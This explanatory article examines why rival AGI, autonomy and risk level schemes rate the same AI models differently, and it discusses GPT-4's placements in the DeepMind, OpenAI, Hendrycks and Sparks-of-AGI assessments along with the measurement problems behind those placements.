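# How rival AGI and autonomy scales rate the same AI models differently

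## What it means to place an AI model on a level scheme

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Researchers and companies have published scales for judging how close an AI system is to AGI, and others for judging how independently it acts or how dangerous it could be. A level scheme is a scale that sorts AI systems into ordered levels, stages or percentages. A placement is the level a particular rater gives a system on a particular date.

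Different sources often rate the same system differently, as they did with GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) counted the leading language models of the day as AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, put the same generation of models at "Emerging AGI", its lowest AGI level. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) reported that OpenAI's own five-stage scale put the conversational AI then available at Level 1. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4 at 27%, where 100% is AGI.

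Changes in the model cannot explain the spread, because the 27% is for the 2023 version of GPT-4, the same generation that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already called AGI.

### Five kinds of scheme

The schemes in circulation fall into five kinds.

- Performance ladders rank a system by how well it does against people. On the DeepMind ladder, "Competent AGI" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.
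- Stage sequences list kinds of ability in the order their makers expect them to arrive. OpenAI's stages, as listed in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), are Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations.
- Percentage scores turn many test results into one number. Hendrycks and colleagues use a cognitive battery, a set of tests covering separate mental abilities, and add up ten areas worth 10% each.
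- Autonomy levels describe how much a system does without a person directing or approving it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, have five, running from the user as operator to the user as observer.
- Risk tiers tie a dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra, released that September, at "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the company strengthened its protections accordingly.

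The five kinds of scheme differ in what they count as progress. Only the first three measure closeness to AGI. A system can reach a high risk tier through one skill, such as breaking into computers, and a fairly simple program can run unsupervised for weeks. People still read all five as measures of how advanced a model is, which causes some of the apparent contradictions between ratings.

### The parts of a placement

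A full placement has six parts: the system rated, the tasks, the comparison group (the people the system is compared with), the aggregation rule (how results on many tasks become one verdict), the rater and the date. Placements often circulate in a short form, such as "GPT-4 is Level 1", that leaves out nearly all of these. Aguilera Briones (2026) makes this point in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* about the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which no one can check until someone specifies which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side is allowed.

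*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes the complaint further, arguing that "human-level" is only a sociological comparison and cannot define anything, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no canonical set of tasks or agreed way of adding up abilities. That seems too strong for practical purposes. A claim that a model is "human-level" becomes testable once a rater specifies the comparison group, the tasks and the method of adding up abilities. But raters specify these differently, or leave some of them open.

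The schemes compare AI models with different groups of people. For Level 2 and above, Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so only people literate and fluent in English count when the task is English writing. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind proposal, calls for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues also left the aggregation rule to future research, along with the list of tasks. They expected the share of tasks a system must pass to be very high but probably short of 100%.

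Suppose a testing firm rates a model named Heron on a scheme with a single threshold, where Level 2 means doing at least as well as the median person. The firm sets five tasks and records the share of people Heron beats on each, first among all adults and then among adults who practise the task.

| Task | All adults beaten | Practised adults beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 97% | 60% |
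| Summarising a contract | 90% | 55% |
| Filling in a tax form | 85% | 52% |
| Writing a short program | 96% | 40% |
| Recalling last week's conversation | 2% | 2% |

Raters using the same table can disagree about whether Heron reaches Level 2. Heron averages 74% against all adults, so a rater who averages the scores will award the level. Its average drops to about 42% against practised adults, and it misses the level. A rater who requires only a majority of tasks above the median passes Heron against either group, since it clears the median on four of the five tasks against all adults and three against practised adults. A rater who goes by the weakest area fails it against either group because of the recall task.

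Changing the tasks can change the result. If the firm drops recall, Heron's average against practised adults rises to just under 52% and Heron passes. Changing the system can have the same effect. If the firm keeps the recall task but lets Heron save notes to a file, recall climbs to 70%, the average rises to about 55%, and Heron passes, but that result applies to Heron with the notes file. The rater matters because Heron's maker might spend weeks tuning the instructions it gives the model, while an outside firm would use plain ones. The date matters because the maker may put a different model behind the same name by spring.

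### Ordered scales and measured scales

Level numbers mostly indicate only rank order. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies to AI the standard classification of scales, which sorts them by how much their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordered (ordinal) scale, any renumbering that keeps the order preserves the information. Levels 1, 2 and 3 could be renumbered 1, 10 and 50, so the distance between two levels means nothing. Perrier's example is a leaderboard, which shows that model A is better than model B but not by how much.

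Measured scales can be renumbered in fewer ways. On an interval scale, one may only replace *x* with *ax + b*, where *a* is positive, so differences between values are meaningful. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one may only multiply by a positive *a*, and "twice as much" makes sense. Length in metres, temperature in kelvin, training time and energy use are all measured on ratio scales.

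The DeepMind scale uses numbers to define its levels, but it only ranks systems and doesn't set the distance between levels. Levels 2, 3 and 4 begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. In percentile points, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 is larger than the step from Level 3 to Level 4 (40 versus 9). But the second step is larger when measured by the share of skilled adults who still outperform the system, which falls fivefold and then tenfold. If skill followed a bell curve, the two steps would be about 1.3 and 1.0 standard deviations. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 is even harder to measure because the comparison group changes from unskilled people to skilled ones.

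Some researchers have tried to build measured scales for AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) aims for ratio scales of the demands a task makes, where zero means no demand. The researchers assign whole-number labels from 0 to 5 and treat them as measurements, following a convention common in the social sciences. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) then checked how evenly spaced the levels are. The working assumption had been that the share *p* of the world's population able to do a task falls by a factor of ten with each level, so the level rises with −log₁₀ *p*. They took test questions with known human results, had language models estimate how the whole world population would do, and fitted this factor separately for each ability. The factor was about 32 for handling volume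 of material, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. It was close to 1 for comprehension, so a higher level there was hardly any harder for people.

Those exact factors are somewhat uncertain. When the team tested its method on groups whose true results it knew, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests and by 12 to 16 on an international school test. But the gap between 32 and 1 is large, and it appeared within a single framework whose designers intended the steps to be equal.

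Percentages can be misread in the same way, though less obviously. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. These look like values on a ratio scale, but it follows that GPT-5 is twice as close to AGI only if a point of mathematics is worth exactly as much as a point of long-term memory. The team chose equal weights to favour breadth.

What, then, of converting one scheme into another? "Level 2" has at least the following meanings.

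| Scheme | Level 2 |
|---|---|
| Performance ladder of Morris and colleagues | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks |
| Autonomy levels of Morris and colleagues | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a person invokes it |
| OpenAI's stages | Problem solving on a par with a person educated to doctorate level |
| Autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues | User and agent plan and carry out the work together |
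| Anthropic's AI Safety Levels | A grade of risk, with matching containment and deployment measures |

The doctorate comparison for OpenAI's second stage comes from press coverage of a company staff meeting, including a report by the news site PYMNTS. Morris and colleagues note that the leading models of 2023 were at Level 1 on their performance scale and Level 2 on Anthropic's risk scale, and the two ratings do not conflict.

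Level schemes that measure different things can't be converted into one another the way Celsius converts to Fahrenheit. They can't even be matched loosely, because they don't always rank systems in the same order. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, and let a much weaker one work through simple tasks alone. An autonomy scale would place the weaker agent higher, even though a performance scale would place it lower.

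Even schemes that all claim to track general ability can rank the same models differently. Perrier notes that if system A beats system B on some tasks and loses on others, there may be no single ordering from less to more capable. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Which ranks higher depends on whether one cares about depth or breadth.

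### The model and the product built on it

A model is the trained network alone. People use a product, which combines the model with standing instructions, an interface and a harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns). Two of the four ratings at the start blur this distinction. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote about ChatGPT, as did Morris and colleagues in their table of examples. ChatGPT is a product, and in 2023 it ran on GPT-4 for paying users and on an older model for everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, scored GPT-4 by name.

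The gap between model and product can be large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for one model on a test in which an AI has to work out unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal harness that let it carry forward notes of its choosing. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost ($19,000 against $26,000), with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize, which runs the test, publishes the two figures separately because it considers them answers to different questions.

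A model's interface can also lower its rating. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" in its narrow field, but added that it might only be "Competent" in practice because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best results.

Burnell and colleagues favour rating the whole system because companies often do not disclose its inner workings, its components may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone would not predict how the product performs. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test. For example, a test of memory for historical dates no longer measures memory if the system searches the internet for them. Their partial remedy is to give the human comparison group the same tools.

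### Different facts and different rules

Two raters can disagree because they accept different facts or because they apply different rules to the same facts. If sharing all their evidence would end the disagreement, it was probably about facts.

Exam results have produced many factual disputes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn that developers often tune a model narrowly to the type of question on a law or medical exam, so a pass may be weak evidence of ability in related work. One rater accepts the pass as evidence of that ability, while another suspects that the model had seen such questions before. An exam with unpublished questions would do much to settle their disagreement. Two honest testers may also get different scores by chance, because a model can give very different answers to the same task on repeated tries.

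The disagreement over whether GPT-4 was AGI is mostly about what the term means, and neither side needs to dispute any test results. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that the models of 2023 invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but they hold that generality is what counts and that these models had it. Morris and colleagues agree that the models were general, but reply that a system that can do mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. Aguilera Briones says that three well-known attempts to define AGI, including the DeepMind ladder and the test battery that scored GPT-4 at 27%, measure three different quantities.

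He tested the idea on a stylised claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could be certified under a definition based on task performance. It was not certified under the DeepMind ladder, the cognitive battery or a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under an economic definition without data on how much human labour AI had replaced. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and says that others would have to repeat the exercise before anyone treats it as validated. The central observation, that the definitions count different things, does not depend on his scoring because anyone can check it by reading the published definitions.

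Some disagreements that look factual are about rules. For example, two raters could test together whether Heron can remember last week's conversation and still record different answers if one allows the notes file and the other does not.

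## 2023: GPT-4 as AGI, as "sparks" of AGI and as the lowest level of AGI

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4*. The team argued that the model showed "sparks" of AGI and was a first step towards more general systems. The Decoder reported that the team defined AGI as a system at the human level. The paper did not propose a scale or assign GPT-4 a level, but other researchers later cited it when assigning their own levels.

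### The Microsoft experiments

According to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), the team had used GPT-4 for six months before OpenAI fine-tuned it for public release, and made its observations while integrating the model with Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bubeck said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that the team began by giving the model mathematical puzzles and asking it to analyse poems. The answers impressed them, but each time Bubeck wondered whether something similar was already on the internet.

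Bubeck therefore looked for a request that nobody was likely to have made before, and asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. The model had to write instructions for the picture without seeing it. The result was abstract and imperfect, but it had the horn, the tail and the other parts of a unicorn. Bubeck was fairly sure that no TikZ unicorn existed online, and the team ran further experiments to check. He concluded that GPT-4 had the concept of a unicorn and had not copied a drawing.

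Bubeck's team did not use standard benchmarks, partly because it did not know what text OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, and that text might have included the questions. Bubeck's example was BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from Google. Its makers had hidden a code in the files to check whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck also found the existing tests too easy, and some of the abilities that interested him have no single right answer. If a model writes a better film review than the human one in the answer key, a test that rewards similarity to the key may give the model's review a low score.

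Tests written for people had a different problem, because they left out abilities that people can be assumed to have. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers don't check, for example, whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and they could not assume that GPT-4 would.

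The team also looked for failures. In one test, they asked GPT-4 to change one digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 so that the total changed in a particular way. A person would try the digits in turn, finding that changing the 3 to a 4 adds 7 and changing the 21 to a 22 adds 27. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and, when that didn't work, kept making mistakes to justify its choice. Bubeck attributed this to the model producing one word after another without a plan, with its own errors becoming part of the text it has to continue. He added that GPT-4 could not yet discover anything new, such as a proof of an unproved theorem. It had a jagged profile (very strong in some areas and weak in others), since it could solve Olympiad-level problems and still make mistakes when adding two numbers.

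Critics mostly attacked the method. WinBuzzer (2023) reported that Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested the paper could be seen as a public relations pitch in the form of research. According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft says new AI exhibits signs of human-like reasoning abilities*, he complained that such papers may not follow established standards of scientific evaluation. Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, conceded that the behaviours were "not always consistent". Microsoft said that the public version of GPT-4 was less capable than the one tested, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments on the same system.

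Sap's complaint seems fair. A drawing of a unicorn shows that a model can do something surprising, but not how often it succeeds at similar tasks. Bubeck's case against benchmarks doesn't solve this problem, because a fixed list of newly written questions, given to both people and the model, would avoid contamination and still allow successes to be counted. The mock interviews came closest to that, and Bubeck himself warned against taking their result at face value. "Sparks" is a modest word, though. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4 could do some things that narrow systems could not, but it is much too thin to show how close GPT-4 was to human level overall.

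### The argument that AGI had already arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further in October 2023, arguing from the contrast with narrow systems. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and IBM's Deep Blue played chess. Engineers chose the tasks in advance and built each system around them. Even a system trained on many tasks was limited to those its engineers had chosen.

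Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said that language models were no longer limited to a list of tasks set in advance. The models covered any topic people had written about online and performed many kinds of task, from summarising to customer support. They conversed in dozens of languages, and some handled images, sound and video as well as text. Most important for the argument, the models could take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the user's request, an ability known as in-context learning. A user could ask for something that no engineer had envisioned, and the model would attempt it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig regarded this as the step from narrow to general intelligence.

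They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its operators could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer lacked. Later computers were faster and had more memory, but they were the same kind of machine. They predicted that future models would improve on those of 2023 in the same way, and that people would come to see the 2023 models as the first AGI. Fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which they considered a separate project.

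The comparison with ENIAC is helpful but imperfect. Anyone can tell from the instructions ENIAC accepted that it was general-purpose, but a language model's range has to be tested task by task.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe general intelligence as continuous and want a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They cite work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on how scoring can create the appearance of a sudden leap. If a test contains only five-digit arithmetic and gives no credit for partly correct answers, small models score zero and larger ones suddenly do well. When the test includes shorter problems and gives partial credit, the same models improve gradually. Yet the essay's headline claim is that models have crossed a threshold. The two positions are consistent if the threshold concerns only the range of tasks and skill is a matter of degree.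 But then a model that attempted every request and failed at nearly all of them would also be AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig avoid that result by saying that the models perform "competently", which reintroduces a standard of performance.

Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, a reply written with the computer scientist Ernie Davis, disputed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in language and that testers can score. Marcus and Davis thought the models were not competent at many such tasks, including summarising, writing factual prose, reading a full-length book and cross-examining a hostile witness. They also wrote that the models could not reliably count or follow the rules of chess, and that Marcus's nine-year-old was better at five-digit multiplication. No one outside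 the companies knew how many law exams GPT-4 had trained on, so its exam results were hard to interpret.

They also objected that nobody can know which parts of AGI are the most important until somebody has built it, so it was premature to announce that those parts were done. They also argued that technology is often useful beyond its original purpose. For example, companies developed graphics chips for video games and researchers later used them to train AI, but that does not make the chips AGI.

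The list of failures seriously weakens "pretty much any", because even a few clear exceptions count against a claim that broad. The graphics chip is a weaker example because somebody has to write a new program before it does anything new, whereas a language model will attempt a task as soon as a user describes it, and that difference was the original point.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had offered four explanations for why commentators resisted their conclusion: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that human minds are special, and worry about the economic consequences. They had a good reply to the second group, which includes critics who say a system must use symbolic logic to count as intelligent. A well-made test, they argued, should settle the matter however the system works inside. But this reply does not address Marcus and Davis's main objection, which was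 that the models would fail such a test.

Critics also accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of lowering the standard for AGI. Marcus and Davis called the essay "goal-post shifting", and a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), described it in similar terms. Marcus and Davis also asked Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had helped popularise the term AGI, and reported that he too thought his Google colleagues had lowered the standard.

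### Google DeepMind's two axes

In November 2023, Morris, Legg and six colleagues published a Google DeepMind paper that reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. Under these principles, a rater should judge what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness and human-like understanding are not required. Physical tasks are optional, but the system must be able to learn new tasks and ask for help when it needs it. A system can qualify through testing without being deployed. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score. The scale should mark steps toward AGI as well as the end point.

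The remaining principle is that generality and performance both matter and should be treated separately. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The paper combines six levels of performance with two categories of breadth, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
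|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
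| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can sit four levels above ChatGPT because the scale rates performance and generality on separate axes. AlphaFold outperforms the best scientists at that one task, while ChatGPT can be used for nearly any task but does most of them to a much lower standard.

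Every level above "Emerging" compares the system with skilled adults. This makes the scale stricter than it first appears, because the median skilled adult is a different person for each task. Few people could match the median practitioner at drafting contracts, writing software and translating Portuguese. If the task list included many such specialised skills, a typical adult would fall short of Level 2, and a "Competent AGI" would be more broadly skilled than any human. Morris and colleagues accept that people perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent, but they use the point only to argue that a system need not pass every task.

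The comparison group also makes Level 1 very wide. It ranges from roughly the ability of someone with no training to just below that of the median practitioner, so a model could improve a great deal and keep the same rating.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that AGI had already arrived. Morris and colleagues reply that generality must be paired with reliable performance, but they still classify the definition behind that claim as "Emerging AGI". OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, is closer to their "Virtuoso AGI". They consider "Competent AGI" the best match for many of the older definitions.

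This arrangement lets people draw opposite conclusions from the same table. One reader can accurately report that DeepMind considers ChatGPT an early form of AGI, because it is on the AGI scale. Another can just as accurately report that AGI in the usual sense has not been achieved, because no system had reached Level 2. Instead of arguing about whether the models are AGI, people are then arguing about which level should count as AGI.

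The scale only partly measures reliability. A percentile compares a system's performance with people's, so a model that wrote excellent programs seven times out of ten and broken ones the other three might still beat the median programmer on average. Morris and colleagues do not say how a tester should treat repeated attempts at one task. Counting only the tasks a system does correctly nearly every time would fit their reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig better than using percentiles alone.

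### How the 2023 models got Level 1

As of September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models "Competent" at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only "Emerging" (Level 1) at most tasks, including mathematics and those that depend on getting facts right. Because the models were at Level 1 on most tasks, they were rated Level 1 overall. The paper recommends that developers publish a model's levels on different kinds of task when they release it, which would give users more information than the overall rating.

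The table lists the product ChatGPT rather than GPT-4, but we can reasonably infer that the rating covers GPT-4 too. Morris and colleagues were describing the leading language models as a class. They also place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at "Emerging" and name GPT-4 among the systems that the pair had in mind. This inference is not based on DeepMind testing GPT-4 against skilled adults.

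Nobody tested ChatGPT that way for the paper either. The paper describes the examples in its table as approximations based on published descriptions and experience with deployed systems. The evidence behind "Emerging AGI" was therefore no more systematic than the evidence behind "sparks". Nobody had calculated a percentile for ChatGPT, so its rating was not a measurement, although the percentiles that define the levels make it look like one.

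"Levels of AGI" says that clear-cut classification would need a standard benchmark, but it doesn't propose one because the work is complex and needs contributions from many organisations and disciplines. It recommends that the benchmark cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity, and include some open-ended tasks that people would have to judge. Testers would keep adding new tasks, since no list could include everything a general system might do. The paper leaves open, among other things, whether some abilities, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory, and whether the people in the comparison group may use tools, including AI tools.

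"Levels of AGI" also doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most", and gives a 90% threshold as an example of a rule it hesitates to adopt. This hardly mattered for the 2023 models, which the paper rates below Level 2 on most tasks. It would matter for a model that reached Level 2 on, say, 80% of tasks.

### A rule for failing and a rule for passing

The paper contains two rules for deciding whether a system has reached a level, and they can give opposite answers. Under the first, a tester can show that a system is not AGI at a given level by finding several tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot do adequately. Under the second, a system can be assumed, for practical purposes, to have reached a level if it passes most of the benchmark at that level, including new tasks the testers add.

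Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks that people can typically do, and a model reaches the "Competent" standard on 470. It qualifies for Level 2 under the second rule because it has passed 94% of the tasks, but not under the first, because the 30 it failed are surely "several". A larger benchmark makes the conflict worse. If testers expand the list to 5,000 tasks and the pass rate stays at 94%, the model still qualifies under the second rule, but it now has 300 failures counting against it under the first.

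The paper gives some grounds for reconciling the two rules. Morris and colleagues attach their remark about not fixing a percentage to the word "several", so they may have meant the rules to describe a single cut-off from either side. In that case the rules agree, but nobody can use them to classify a borderline system until someone chooses the cut-off. Morris and colleagues also expect that, at some point, the remaining failures will be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. If so, a system that passes the benchmark would fail only at unusual tasks, and the rule about things people can typically do would not apply to it.

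That expectation does not fit the language models of 2023 because their abilities were uneven. They failed at ordinary tasks but succeeded at difficult ones. Bubeck's examples were failing at simple addition and solving Olympiad problems.

If the failing rule were applied strictly, ChatGPT would not qualify even for Level 1, "Emerging AGI", and would drop off the general side of the scale altogether. Level 1 compares a model with an unskilled person, and most unskilled people can count reliably, multiply long numbers with pen and paper, and remember yesterday's conversation. Marcus and Davis had named two of these as things the models could not do, and Bubeck had pointed to the third as something that tests for people never cover. Morris and colleagues evidently went by performance on most tasks instead, and the Level 1 rating depends on that choice.

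### "Embryonic", and "far from transformative"

Two other papers rated GPT-4 at about the same time and reached verdicts that sound low, for quite different reasons.

*How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) draws on DeepMind's six principles but uses only three levels: Embryonic, Superhuman and Ultimate. (This is a different team from the one behind the autonomy levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang.) An Embryonic AGI matches or beats people on specific benchmark tasks and can assist them in some fields. A Superhuman AGI can fully replace people in real-world tasks. An Ultimate AGI can improve itself without human help and, according to the paper, may never exist. The paper gives GPT-4 as its example of the first level. It cites the Sparks paper as evidence that AI had reached this lowest level in many domains, whereas Bubeck's team had presented the same results as early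 signs of something new.

Feng, Jin and colleagues list 17 characteristics and mark which of them each level has. Level 1, the lowest, has three: it surpasses people in specific domains, runs as a stable and fast service, and follows instructions accurately. In their table, a Level 1 system does not generalise knowledge across domains or adapt to novel situations with little human help. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called GPT-4's generation AGI because it had roughly these two abilities. Both papers therefore apply the term AGI to such models, but Feng, Jin and colleagues do so while denying that the models generalise.

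Feng, Jin and colleagues also combine breadth and depth in a single scale, so a program that beats everyone at one game appears closer to AGI than GPT-4. They say that very few systems have reached Level 2 except in highly specialised domains, such as the game of Go. In the DeepMind table, which rates narrow and general AI separately, a Go program is "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and has no general rating.

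*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges had defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and took it to require robots for jobs that need a body, deployment at scale, and a cost below $25 an hour. They multiplied ten separate probabilities to estimate a 0.4% chance of it by 2043.

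Their appendix describes GPT-4 fairly generously. They call it superhuman in some aspects because it outperformed most people on most standardised tests and wrote faster and more cheaply than anyone could. They also call it general in some aspects, because nobody had designed it for one narrow problem and it could learn from examples in a request. The last two reasons were among the main ones Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave four months later for calling such models AGI.

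The forecasters nevertheless judged GPT-4 to be far from transformative AGI because it could not keep learning over time, had little self-knowledge, and was poor at planning and searching through options. They also considered cost. One call to GPT-4 could cost up to $2, and they estimated that a system making a thousand calls a second, to reflect and compare lines of thought, could easily exceed $100,000 an hour, 4,000 times their limit. Under DeepMind's principles, the same system could qualify as AGI at any price, since it only has to demonstrate the ability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that human-level AI that is too expensive to use widely may well arrive before 2043, and it would not count under the contest's definition.

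Their verdict is about the economy, so it is compatible with nearly everything else that people said about GPT-4 in 2023. Quoting "far from AGI" without the word "transformative" would change the claim.

### Changes in the retelling

Other ratings from that year did change as people repeated them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude as examples. When Morris and colleagues summarised the essay a few weeks later, they listed GPT-4, Bard, Llama 2 and Claude. The small change from ChatGPT to GPT-4 turned a remark about a product into a rating of a particular model.

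Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, made a larger change by giving "ChatGPT4.5 and Bard" as examples of Level 1 in their summary of the DeepMind levels. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, more than a year after the DeepMind assessment, so Morris and colleagues cannot have rated it. This is probably a slip, but anyone relying on the summary would think that DeepMind had examined a recent model and found it no better than "Emerging". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe Levels 2 to 5 as higher levels of generality, although the DeepMind levels measure performance and treat generality separately.

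Morris and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of a machine learning conference in July 2024, and later writers often cite it with that year. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that on this account AI systems of around 2024 reach only "Emerging AGI", though the judgement behind that label dates from September 2023. By January 2024, a revised version of the table listed Gemini, which Google had announced in December 2023.

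## 2024: OpenAI's five stages, with GPT-4 at stage one and o1 at stage two

OpenAI presented its own scale to employees at a staff meeting on 9 July 2024, eight months after the DeepMind paper, and a company spokesperson described it to the press that week. According to Bloomberg, executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the five stages, which OpenAI calls levels. The company planned to ask employees, investors and its board for comments and might then adjust the stages.

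The coverage gave most definitions in two versions, a short one from an OpenAI document that Axios quoted and a fuller one from Bloomberg.

| Stage | Short definition | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The AI available in July 2024, which can converse with people |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
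| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The short versions of the stage descriptions are easier to satisfy. A program that books a restaurant table could count as an agent under the document's wording because it takes an action, but it is far from being able to work for several days on someone's behalf. Software that helps a chemist choose which compounds to test aids invention but does not invent anything itself. Two raters could therefore put the same system at different stages while both quoting OpenAI correctly.

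Stage two is the only one that compares the system with a particular kind of person, someone with a doctorate solving basic problems without tools. This is an odd comparison, because a doctorate may give little advantage on basic problems. Taking away the person's tools also lowers the standard, since a physicist without a calculator or reference books is slower and makes more mistakes. The definition doesn't specify whether the AI must work without tools too, or whether the problems must come from the person's own field. A model might match a chemist much more easily on history questions than on chemistry.

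Axios suspected that AI companies might just be replacing one vague term with others, because "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that AGI was not on the list and asked whether OpenAI would claim it at stage five, at stage four if an AI helped to cure cancer, or at some unannounced stage six. The answer had commercial consequences, because OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence at the time covered only technology from before that point. Goldman speculated that the vagueness might be deliberate. Whatever the motive, a stage number doesn't show whether OpenAI believes it has built AGI.

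Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that for each of the five stages, one could find people who would call it AGI, as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. He hoped the stages would give a more specific idea of progress than a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is AGI.

### What OpenAI was rating at stage one

At the July meeting, executives told staff they believed the company was at stage one and "on the cusp" of stage two. Bloomberg did not report a stage for GPT-4 itself. Its stage-one rating is an inference, based on the facts that stage one covered the conversational AI then available and that OpenAI's best products ran on GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o.

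The leadership also showed staff a research project involving GPT-4. A person familiar with the meeting said OpenAI thought the project showed new skills that amounted to human-like reasoning. The spokesperson would say only that the company always tests new capabilities internally.

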